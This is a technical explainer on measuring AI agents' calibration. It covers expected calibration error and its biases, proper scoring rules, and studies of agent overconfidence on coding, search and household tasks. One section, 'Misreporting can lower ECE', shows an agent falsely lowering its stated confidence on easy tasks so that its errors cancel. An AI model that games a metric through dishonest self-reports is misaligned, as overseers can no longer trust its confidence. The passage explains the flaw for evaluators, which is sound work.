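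The squared version of the error has an exact formula. If a bin holds n_b of a calibrated agent's N tasks, at confidence c, its squared gap averages roughly c(1 − c)/n_b, and its weight in the sum is n_b/N. The n_b cancels, so each bin adds about c(1 − c)/N however many tasks it contains. When confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, c(1 − c) averages 1/6, so K bins total about K/(6N). *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) derives this result with a correction for empty bins, which is negligible here. Ten bins and 100 tasks give 0.0167, or a root-mean-square gap of 0.13.

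Roelofs and colleagues found the same inflation in simulations with realistic confidences. They fitted distributions to the outputs of image classifiers, generated outcomes for which they knew the true calibration error, and compared it with the estimate. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. They also found that, with false alarms held at 5%, an evaluator with fewer than 500 cases, as in most agent evaluations, could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 cases. These thresholds apply only roughly to ordinary ECE because they used the root-mean-square form of the error.

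The inflation matters little for the first invented agent. If it had been calibrated at the confidences it gave, its expected ECE would have been about 0.07, and values above 0.12 would have been rare, so the observed 0.39 clearly reflects real miscalibration. The inflation matters more after a correction, when the remaining error is supposed to be small. On 100 tasks spread over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of about 0.10, and a drop from 0.12 to 0.09 may be due to chance.

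Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, study a remedy that meteorologists had proposed. For each distinct confidence, it subtracts an estimate of the chance contribution from the squared gap:

(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − accuracy_b(1 − accuracy_b)/(n_b − 1).

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas without it the number of cases grows in proportion to the number of bins. For the first agent, the correction lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.40 to 0.38. For a calibrated agent, it gives values around zero, some negative. The proof covers only squared error. For ordinary ECE, they offer a correction that worked well in their experiments but has no comparable guarantee.

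### How bins hide errors

Binning can also make ECE too low when overconfidence and underconfidence fall in the same bin and cancel. The second agent's data give an ECE of 0.49 with ten equal-width bins and 0 with five. Ten bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the tasks at 0.49 confidence from those at 0.51. With five bins, all the tasks fall in the one between 0.4 and 0.6, where the mean confidence and the success rate are both 0.50.

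Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error never exceeds the true error. They also show that for any fixed set of bins there are cases where the binned error is 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. They then recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Finer bins also increase the upward bias, which may explain part of the rise, though this bias is much weaker with 25,000 images than with 100 tasks.

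An evaluator therefore has to balance two opposite biases. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. It also depends on the true calibration curve, which the evaluator doesn't know. Chatterjee and Barber cite a recommendation to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of cases. Setting it equal to the cube root would give about five bins for 100 tasks and ten for 1,000.

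These choices can change which system looks best. Nixon and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design on each of several datasets and ranked them with many variants of calibration error, which differed in binning, in whether they squared the gaps and in other details. The rankings agreed poorly. Average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, were at most about 0.6 on one dataset and 0.35 on another. Classifiers trained alike may barely differ in calibration, so some of this disagreement is probably noise. But small differences in ECE between similar systems are just what many papers report. (Another of their criticisms, that ECE ignores the probabilities of the classes a classifier didn't choose, does not affect agents with a single success label.)

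Choosing better bins can't fully solve the problem, because the population ECE is unstable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example in which a forecast of 0.5 for every case has an ECE of 0, but an arbitrarily small change to that forecast raises the ECE to 0.5. The second agent is a simple version of this, since moving its confidences by 0.01, from 0.50 to 0.49 and 0.51, raises its ECE from 0 to 0.49.

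If confidence can take any value in some interval, no method can estimate ECE accurately for every possible agent. Chatterjee and Barber state this result for squared error. For any estimator, there is a case where its average is off by at least c(1 − c)/2, where c is a confidence inside the interval. This bound is 0.125 when c = 0.5. Collecting more data does not reduce this worst-case error.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly where the jumps occur and examines what they mean for existing results. The bad cases require success rates that change sharply between nearly equal confidences. Chatterjee and Barber think ordinary classifiers rarely behave like this, and an agent that always succeeded at 0.51 and never at 0.49 would be odd. The impossibility result also does not apply when confidence can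 take only a limited number of values. An agent that states whole percentages has at most 101 of them, so an evaluator with enough runs can measure the success rate at each one without bins. The main obstacle for stated confidence is therefore the number of runs, while token-probability confidence also has the theoretical problem.

### Misreporting can lower ECE

Suppose an agent has reported a confidence of 0.8 on ten tasks and succeeded on six. It now gets ten easy tasks that it is practically certain to solve. If it reports 1.0 on these, the first ten tasks still have a gap of 0.2 between confidence and success rate, and its ECE over all twenty is 0.10. If it falsely reports 0.8 instead, sixteen of the twenty tasks at 0.8 succeed and the ECE is 0, because its underconfidence on the easy tasks cancels out its overconfidence on the first ten.

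The Brier score does not reward this. It is 0.14 with the honest reports and 0.16 with the false ones. More generally, if the true chance of success is p, reporting c has an expected Brier score of

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at c = p. A measure with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule, and ECE is not one.

Even if the agent isn't scheming, a developer who picks the prompt or training method with the lowest ECE may end up with one that pulls every confidence toward the base rate, which is an easy way to get a low ECE. Rabanser and colleagues report ECE, AUROC and the Brier score for their agents, but use only the Brier score, which is a proper score, as their overall measure of predictability. Nixon and colleagues point out that proper scores don't guarantee good calibration either, since models trained on them are often miscalibrated.

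### Variants of ECE

Most alternatives keep the idea of an average gap but change either the bins or how the gaps are combined. The table compares them on the two invented agents. The second agent's values for root-mean-square and maximum error assume ten equal-width bins.

| Measure | How it combines the gaps | First agent | Second agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, equal-width bins | Weighted average of absolute gaps | 0.39 | 0.49 with ten bins, 0 with five | Depends on the bin edges |
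| Equal-count ECE | The same average, over bins with equal numbers of tasks | 0.39 | 0.49 with four bins, 0.39 with five | Has to split tied confidences |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | Square root of the weighted average of squared gaps | 0.40 | 0.49 | Biased upward unless corrected |
| Maximum calibration error | Largest gap in any bin | 0.45 | 0.49 | Often determined by a small bin |
| Smooth ECE | Average gap after smoothing over nearby confidences | 0.39 | 0.06 | Less suited to a few round values |

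Every measure gives nearly the same result for the first agent, because it is overconfident at every confidence level. Splitting tied confidences between bins leaves its equal-count ECE at 0.39, unless the file order puts almost all the successes in one bin.

Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins throughout the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, largely because classifier confidences cluster near 1. ECE values from the two methods are not directly comparable, and *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) notes that equal-width bins typically give lower values. Roelofs and colleagues also propose adding equal-count bins as long as the success rate never falls from one bin to the next. In ten tests on image classifiers, ECE with this rule picked the same recalibration method as their best estimate of the true calibration error seven times, compared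 with three for standard ECE.

Root-mean-square calibration error gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. Maximum calibration error measures only the largest gap, and *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) describes it as a robustness check. It is useful when one badly calibrated region could do serious harm, but it needs many tasks in each bin. The calibrated agent with ten tasks in each of ten groups has about a 70% chance of showing a gap of 0.25 or more in at least one group.

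*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces bins with a kernel, a bell-shaped weight of width σ. At each point on the confidence scale, the method averages the differences between label and confidence over the surrounding tasks, giving nearby tasks the most weight. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages across the scale. A wider kernel smooths away more of the error. The method uses the width at which σ equals the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to set it.

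The advantage of smooth ECE is its stability. An agent's distance from calibration is the smallest average change in its confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE is always between half this distance and twice its square root. The second agent becomes calibrated if each confidence moves by 0.01, to 0.50, so its smooth ECE can't exceed 0.2, and the calculated value is 0.06. The value is low because the agent is close to a calibrated forecast, although that forecast is an uninformative constant. Like ordinary ECE, smooth ECE doesn't measure discrimination. Błasiok and Nakkiran themselves consider one bin per value a very reasonable choice for forecasters who use only multiples of 10%, as many agents do when they state their confidence.

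Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE estimates the squared calibration error without using bins or a kernel. It sorts the tasks by confidence, subtracts each task's confidence from its label, multiplies the differences of neighbouring tasks and averages the products. If the agent is calibrated, neighbouring differences are unrelated and the products average 0. If it is overconfident around some value, both differences tend to be negative there, so their product tends to be positive. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error. The basic version assumes that no two tasks have the same confidence, so stated confidences, which often repeat, need the extended version.

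The estimate is still noisy after its bias is removed. For a calibrated agent with evenly spread confidences and 100 tasks, rankECE has a standard error of about 0.018. Rejecting perfect calibration at the 5% level requires a rankECE above 0.030, which corresponds to a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.17. The test would miss an agent with exactly that much miscalibration about half the time.

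### What to report beside ECE

A report of ECE should include the number of tasks and runs, the binning rule, the mean confidence and the base rate. It should also give the ECE that a calibrated agent would have got by chance. The resampling procedure for consistency bars gives this with little extra work, by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from the agent's own confidences and computing the ECE. When there are several runs per task, an interval for the observed ECE requires resampling by task.

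For discrimination, the report needs the AUROC and the Brier score, with the Brier score of a constant forecast at the base rate for comparison. The reliability diagram, with its counts, shows where on the confidence scale the errors occur. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends showing sharpness, a property related to Murphy's resolution, in the diagram. In its experiments, two recalibration methods were hard to compare on smooth ECE plots that didn't show sharpness.

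The first invented agent attempted 100 tasks once each, with a mean confidence of 0.81 and a base rate of 0.42. With one bin per stated value, its ECE was 0.39 (95% interval about 0.29 to 0.49), whereas a calibrated agent would average 0.07. Its Brier score was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the constant forecast. Its AUROC was 0.56, with an interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.67, which includes the chance level of 0.5.

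## What calibration measurements of agents have found

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex judge patches it had written. The model's ECE was 0.42, its Brier score 0.40 and its AUROC 0.58, close to the 0.39, 0.40 and 0.56 of the invented agent with 100 tasks. Later studies cover more models and other kinds of tasks, and some collect a confidence estimate at every step. Most find agents overconfident, but the size of the error varies widely with the task and with when the agent gives its estimate.

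### Coding agents before, during and after a task

The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro and required changing an average of 107 lines across four files. The table gives the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected before the task, in an ordinary review of the finished patch, and in a review where they prompted the agent to look for bugs first.

| Model and success rate | When asked | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (95% interval) |
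|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | After | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
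| | After | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The smallest gap between mean confidence and success rate is 20 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 after it looked for bugs. All nine Brier scores are worse than that of a constant forecast at the model's base rate, which would score 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude.

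Before the task, Gemini gave nearly every task a 99% chance of success, so its estimates could not rank most of them. After the task, its ECE was 0.66, although its mean confidence exceeded its success rate by only 0.55. ECE can be larger than that gap only if some bins are underconfident, so Gemini must also have given low confidence to some patches that worked. Across all models and methods, low confidence in successful work was much rarer than high confidence in failed work. Of the estimates for failed tasks, 62% were 0.7 or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3.

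Seeing the finished patch did not clearly help the agents tell good patches from bad ones. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the task than for the ordinary review. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. Their example is a task involving a dark-mode setting in the qutebrowser web browser. Before the task, the estimator predicted that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find and gave a 45% chance of success. The reviewer judged the patch's logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. This explanation may well be right, but the AUROC intervals overlap almost completely. The agreement between the three models is also weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because they all worked on the same 100 tasks.

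Confidence fell during the task. Claude's mean estimate was 0.58 after a quarter of the steps, 0.37 after half and 0.17 after three quarters, the last of which was below its success rate of 27%. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimate fell from 0.67 to 0.47 and Gemini's from 0.87 to 0.67. Claude's estimate fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded (by 0.46) than on those that failed (by 0.38), and for the other two models the size of the fall had no significant relation to the outcome, so a larger fall was not a useful warning of failure.

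Claude's ECE nevertheless improved from 0.31 to 0.19 between the first and second checkpoints, while its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Its average confidence was falling past the base rate, and bringing the two closer together lowers ECE whether or not the agent has learned anything about the task. Gemini may be an exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But with only 22 successes, a 95% interval around 0.64 would run from about 0.50 to 0.78.

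The prompt to look for bugs gave the lowest ECE of the three estimates in the table for every model. It also cut the share of failed patches that reviewers rated at 0.7 or higher from 72% to 45%. The review took about twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. To find out whether the extra work produced better information, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the prompt lowered confidence on patches that worked and on patches that didn't:

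- For GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered both by about the same amount, 0.11 and 0.12. A fitted correction such as Platt scaling can make a uniform shift like this without a second review.
- For Gemini it lowered confidence by 0.05 on working patches and 0.18 on failed ones, and for Claude by 0.08 and 0.16. This is what a better review would look like, although neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

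Asking a second model to assess a patch does not reliably fix overconfidence either. On 25 tasks, every combination of assessing model and patch-writing model was overconfident. The models did not consistently favour their own patches: GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own an average confidence of 0.74 and Gemini's 0.51, while Gemini gave its own 0.72 and GPT's 0.91. Agreement between models was also a poor guide to whether a prediction was right. When Kaddour and colleagues counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, the three models made the same prediction before the task in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

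### Are newer models better calibrated?

In work presented at ICML 2026, Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration was poor in many of the older models and noticeably better in recent ones, with Claude models doing particularly well on both τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors.

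An agent's calibration can improve because it succeeds more often, even if it gets no better at telling which tasks it will succeed on. If an agent always states a confidence of 0.90 and succeeds on 25% of its tasks, its ECE is 0.65. If a newer version states the same confidence and succeeds on 80%, the ECE falls to 0.10. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Success rates have risen this much on some benchmarks. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday tasks through simulated apps.

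Rising success rates probably explain part, but not all, of the trend that Rabanser and colleagues found. Claude models' confidence stayed well aligned with their success rates as tasks got harder, whereas an agent that always stated 0.90 would become much more overconfident on the hardest tasks. Plotting mean confidence and success rate separately for each model would show how much each contributed to the improvement.

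The τ-bench trend in discrimination is also based on only 26 tasks. If an agent has a true AUROC of 0.7 and solves half of them, sampling error can move the measured value by about 0.2 in either direction. Running each task five times reduces this error, but it would still be about 0.09 even if all 130 runs were independent. A consistent trend across 15 models is better evidence than a comparison of two, but all 15 attempted the same tasks.

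These results are more encouraging than those of Kaddour and colleagues, but the two studies are compatible. Claude Opus 4.5 is in both, and several differences could explain why it looked so overconfident on the coding tasks:

- **The tasks were harder for it.** It solved 27% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so even a mean confidence of 0.5 would have been 23 points too high.
- **The estimator had less information.** The coding reviewers saw only a patch and a repository, whereas the agents on GAIA and τ-bench rated their own work with its full history in view, including any error messages.
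- **The comparison was different.** Three models from about the same time can't show whether calibration is improving from one generation to the next.

These two papers don't show which of the first two differences matters more. An evaluator could find out by giving the same agents both kinds of task and using both methods of asking for their confidence. The papers' findings on discrimination differ less. Discrimination was close to chance in the coding experiment, and it did not clearly improve on GAIA over two years of new models.

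Outside agent tasks, the evidence for steady improvement is weaker still. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Answering multiple-choice questions is much simpler than repairing software, so these results are weak evidence of how the same models would perform as agents.

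The available evidence for models released since mid-2026 is indirect. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested whether agents can predict and control how long they work. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated how long a task would take them. This doesn't show whether they would be overconfident about succeeding, because an agent can misjudge its speed and still predict which tasks it will fail.

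### Web search, code execution and confidence in wrong answers

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, published in January 2026, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues examine whether an agent's calibration depends on the kind of tool it uses. They ran a pilot study on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, with a search tool for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. They tested three versions of the model on each set of questions: one without tools, one prompted to use the tool, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use it.

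They then averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions that all three versions got wrong. This is a good precaution, because a better version would otherwise have a different, harder set of wrong answers, and the averages would not be comparable.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy without tool / prompted / trained | Confidence when wrong, without tool / prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
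| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% / 34.3% / 43.1% | 0.879 / 0.901 / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% / 22.4% / 27.4% | 0.859 / 0.911 / 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% / 4.4% / 18.2% | 0.968 / 0.915 / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% / 5.8% / 19.8% | 0.968 / 0.904 / 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% / 48.6% / 77.0% | 0.971 / 0.913 / 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers with search and less confident in them with code. The differences between the version without tools and the trained version were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues attribute the opposite effects to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns results, often with words that match the question, but they contain no signal that the model's answer is wrong. A code interpreter returns an error message when a program crashes.

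A model's confidence in its wrong answers can rise while its average overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) falls, and vice versa. On Natural Questions, training the model to search raised its confidence in wrong answers by 7 points and its accuracy by 28. If it was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its average overconfidence fell from roughly 0.72 to 0.52. On MATH-500, prompting the model to use code, without training it to, lowered its confidence in wrong answers by 6 points and its accuracy by 15, so its overconfidence probably rose from about 0.34 to 0.43.

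The pilot therefore shows only that this model was more confident in its wrong answers when it had searched, not that search makes agents worse calibrated. That is still a problem for a user who relies on low confidence to catch mistakes, even if the ECE goes down.

The feedback explanation is plausible but untested. All the search questions were factual and all the code questions were mathematical, so the subject matter could explain part of the difference. One way to check would be to hide the interpreter's error messages from the model. The search results may also not carry over to the live web, because the trained agent's accuracies match those in the paper's later training experiment, which used a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Xuan and colleagues say they don't know how the pattern changes with scale, since none of their models had more than 7 billion parameters.

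### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated trajectory

In a study dated August 2026, Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why multiplying an agent's confidences for each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even if every step is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a task succeeds only if both of its steps succeed, and one fair coin flip decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

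The general formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both rates at 0.5, the result is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which gives 0.5 when ρ = 1 and 0 when ρ = −1. Separate step confidences contain no information about ρ. The argument assumes that one failed step ruins the task, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that can repair their mistakes.

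Lin and colleagues examined how strongly steps depend on each other by running agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. Its expert planner can compute how far the agent is from its goal, and a step counts as correct if it doesn't increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of runs will have no wrong step, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the predicted share is 14% and the actual share was 27%. Correct steps tended to occur together, as in the first version of the coin example.

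Ordinary overconfidence can cause more calibration error than this dependence. If an agent states 0.95 confidence at each of four steps but each step succeeds 80% of the time, the product of its confidences is 0.81, while four independent steps would all succeed only 41% of the time. In an experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20 for individual steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for the multiplied confidences. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the error as the correlation did.

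### Trajectory-Checkpoint ECE

The alternative to multiplying is to ask the agent, at several points in a run, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose Trajectory-Checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE) to score these forecasts. It pairs the confidence at every checkpoint with the final success label of that run, puts the pairs from all runs and checkpoints into bins, and computes

TC-ECE = Σ (m_b/M) |success rate_b − mean confidence_b|,

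where m_b is the number of pairs in bin b and M is the total number of pairs. The only change from ordinary ECE is that one run contributes several pairs. The evaluator must choose the checkpoints by a rule that doesn't depend on the confidences, such as "every step."

This makes long runs count more than short ones, which can change the result considerably. In one ALFWorld experiment, the agent completed 32% of its runs, but only 11% of the checkpoints came from successful runs, because the failed runs were much longer. Lin and colleagues therefore also describe a version that weights every run equally. Error bars need to be computed by resampling whole runs, since all the checkpoints in a run share one label.

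Lin and colleagues also calculate a signed gap for each step to detect errors that cancel out in the pooled score. The gap is the mean confidence at that step minus the success rate of the runs that reached it, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The table gives their results for four models. HotpotQA here is a short search task limited to six steps, while ALFWorld runs could take up to 50.

| Model | Task | Mean steps | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | TC-ECE |
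|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 3.2 | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 2.7 | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 33.5 | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 38.3 | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.650 |

All four agents were overconfident late in the run and worse calibrated than they had been early on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Lin and colleagues tested on 28 August 2026, solved more HotpotQA questions than Qwen2.5-32B, but its TC-ECE was twice as high. Gemini's late calibration gap was measured from only 13 checkpoints, so its size is very uncertain.

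For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap rose steadily from −0.17 at the first step to +0.32 at the sixth. Its pooled TC-ECE of 0.125 does not show this change. A fitted correction lowered the pooled score to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but left the late overconfidence practically unchanged. Computing ECE separately at each step did not reveal the pattern either. The worst step had an ECE 2.3 times the pooled value, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have a ratio of about 2.2, because few runs reach the later steps and small groups inflate ECE.

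Agents become overconfident late in a run because successful runs usually end early, so the runs still going at step 40 are mostly failures. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's runs on the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while its runs on the hardest type took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. An agent that gave the same confidence throughout would therefore become more overconfident with every step. To stay calibrated, it has to lower its confidence the longer it goes without succeeding.

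Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with a baseline forecast that uses only the step number. On ALFWorld the baseline ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. On HotpotQA, where most runs have about the same length, the step number is much less informative. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better there than the baseline, whose AUROC was 0.50, although Gemini's probabilities were far less accurate than the baseline's. For Qwen2.5-32B the difference in ranking was too small to be conclusive. Any study of mid-task confidence should therefore include a step-number baseline.

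Llama's AUROC of 0.29 is well below chance, so its higher confidences tended to go with failure. This may be because it grew more confident as its chances got worse. The gaps in the table imply that its mean confidence was about 0.6 in the first ten steps and above 0.8 in the last ten. A fitted correction that preserved the order of the confidences could only flatten them to nearly the same value for every checkpoint. This brought TC-ECE below 0.001, but the resulting forecast gave no information about which runs would fail.

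The ALFWorld agents also stated a confidence in each action, which tended to be too low. Qwen3.5-9B understated its action confidence by 0.23 early in the run and by 0.31 late in it, while its forecast for the whole task was far too high at the end. An agent's calibration on individual actions therefore doesn't show how well calibrated its task forecasts are, or the reverse.

The agents had low average confidence in their actions but were still confident in their mistakes. When they made their first wrong move, their mean confidence in it was 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B. About 60% of these runs later got back to where they had been before the mistake, but at most 10% completed the task. The agents had used up too many of their steps by then, so a warning at step 40 would usually have come too late.

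The evidence on long runs comes from two small open models, and the only frontier model in the study did short tasks, so larger models may handle ALFWorld differently. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues left ALFWorld out of their main comparison because failure there is so easy to recognise that simple self-assessment works nearly as well as it can. However, they used much larger models and asked for the assessment after the run had ended, when an agent can check whether the object is where it should be. At step 20, the agent still has to predict whether the object will get there.

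## What temperature scaling does to a confidence score

Most of the agents in these studies were overconfident, so the obvious correction is to lower their confidences afterwards. Temperature scaling does this with a single fitted constant, and it corrects some classifiers almost completely. But no temperature can move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, a limit that rarely matters for classifiers but can matter for an agent's confidence in its own success.

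### The method for classifiers

A classifier with K classes computes K logits z₁ to z_K. Temperature scaling divides all of them by the same positive constant T before the softmax, so the confidence becomes

confidence = max over k of exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T).

Softmax turned the logits 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. A T above 1 lowers the top probability and a T below 1 raises it. The first class has the largest probability at every T, so the classifier's predictions and accuracy stay the same.

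Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples the classifier did not train on. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the true class). An example whose true class was given a probability of 0.67 has a loss of about 0.4, and one whose true class was given 0.09 has a loss of about 2.4. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so even a crude search will find its minimum.

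In one 2017 experiment, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories. They fitted T on 5,000 images and measured the ECE on 10,000 others. They suggest that a network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, although its accuracy on new images doesn't rise to match. When they fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal. This suggests that the network's overconfidence was roughly uniform, so a single constant could remove most of it.

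More recent results are mixed. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) used two untuned language models as classifiers in twelve languages. The MASSIVE dataset has 60 classes, one for each type of request a user might make to an assistant. The XNLI dataset has three, for whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Šuppa and Kopčan fitted one temperature per model and dataset on English examples and used it for all twelve languages. The ECE columns give the lowest and highest values across the languages.

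| Model | Dataset | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | MASSIVE | 0.65 | 0.132–0.199 | 0.029–0.088 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MASSIVE | 0.68 | 0.124–0.254 | 0.027–0.087 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | XNLI | 1.24 | 0.134–0.347 | 0.116–0.299 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | XNLI | 0.22 | 0.059–0.329 | 0.035–0.283 |

On MASSIVE, both temperatures are below 1, so scaling made the models more confident, and their ECE fell by more than half. Scaling helped much less on XNLI. A temperature fitted on English may suit other languages badly, but that can't fully explain the result, because the larger model's ECE was at least 0.116 in all twelve languages, including English.

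A single temperature can also make calibration worse. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested Laya, a small model that returns a probability for each option in a list. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five. Using one temperature for all questions raised ECE from 0.073 to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each type of question lowered the average of the groups' ECEs from 0.143 to 0.073. The questions and their labels came from language models, so the exact figures may not carry over to other data.

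### Three operations that share a name

"Temperature" can refer to three different operations on a language model or an agent.

| Operation | How to choose T | What it can change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling logits with a fitted T | Log loss on held-out labels | The probability of every class or token | The top class, any text already written, the success label |
| Rescaling one success confidence | Log loss on held-out success labels | The confidence | The agent's work, the success label, the ranking of tasks |
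| Changing the sampling temperature | The user sets it before the run | The text, the trajectory, the success label and any confidence computed from them | The model's weights |

The first operation needs no new run of the model. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, a 2026 study of whether language models can recognise causal links, recomputed confidences at several temperatures from saved logits for "Yes" and "No". Higher temperatures lowered the ECE of Gemma-31B and made less difference to that of Qwen2.5-72B. When the wrong answer had the higher logit, it also had the higher confidence at every temperature.

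*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that scaling with a single fitted temperature cut the ECE of token-probability confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Scaling did not change how the items ranked by confidence, so sending the least confident ones to a human reviewer would have caught the same mistakes as before scaling.

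With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change which cases have the highest confidence. Suppose a classifier gives its options probabilities of 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17 in one case and 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01 in another. At T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.50 and 0.53, so the second case now has the higher confidence. This can't happen with only two options, because the scaled top probability changes order only when the remaining probability is divided differently among the other options.

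The sampling temperature affects the text as the model generates it, so changing it can lead an agent to make a different first tool call, see a different result and produce a different patch. An evaluator who changes the sampling temperature therefore has to run and grade the tasks again, and any change in ECE may come from a change in the success rate. Semantic confidence depends directly on the sampling temperature, because sampled answers usually agree less often at a higher setting.

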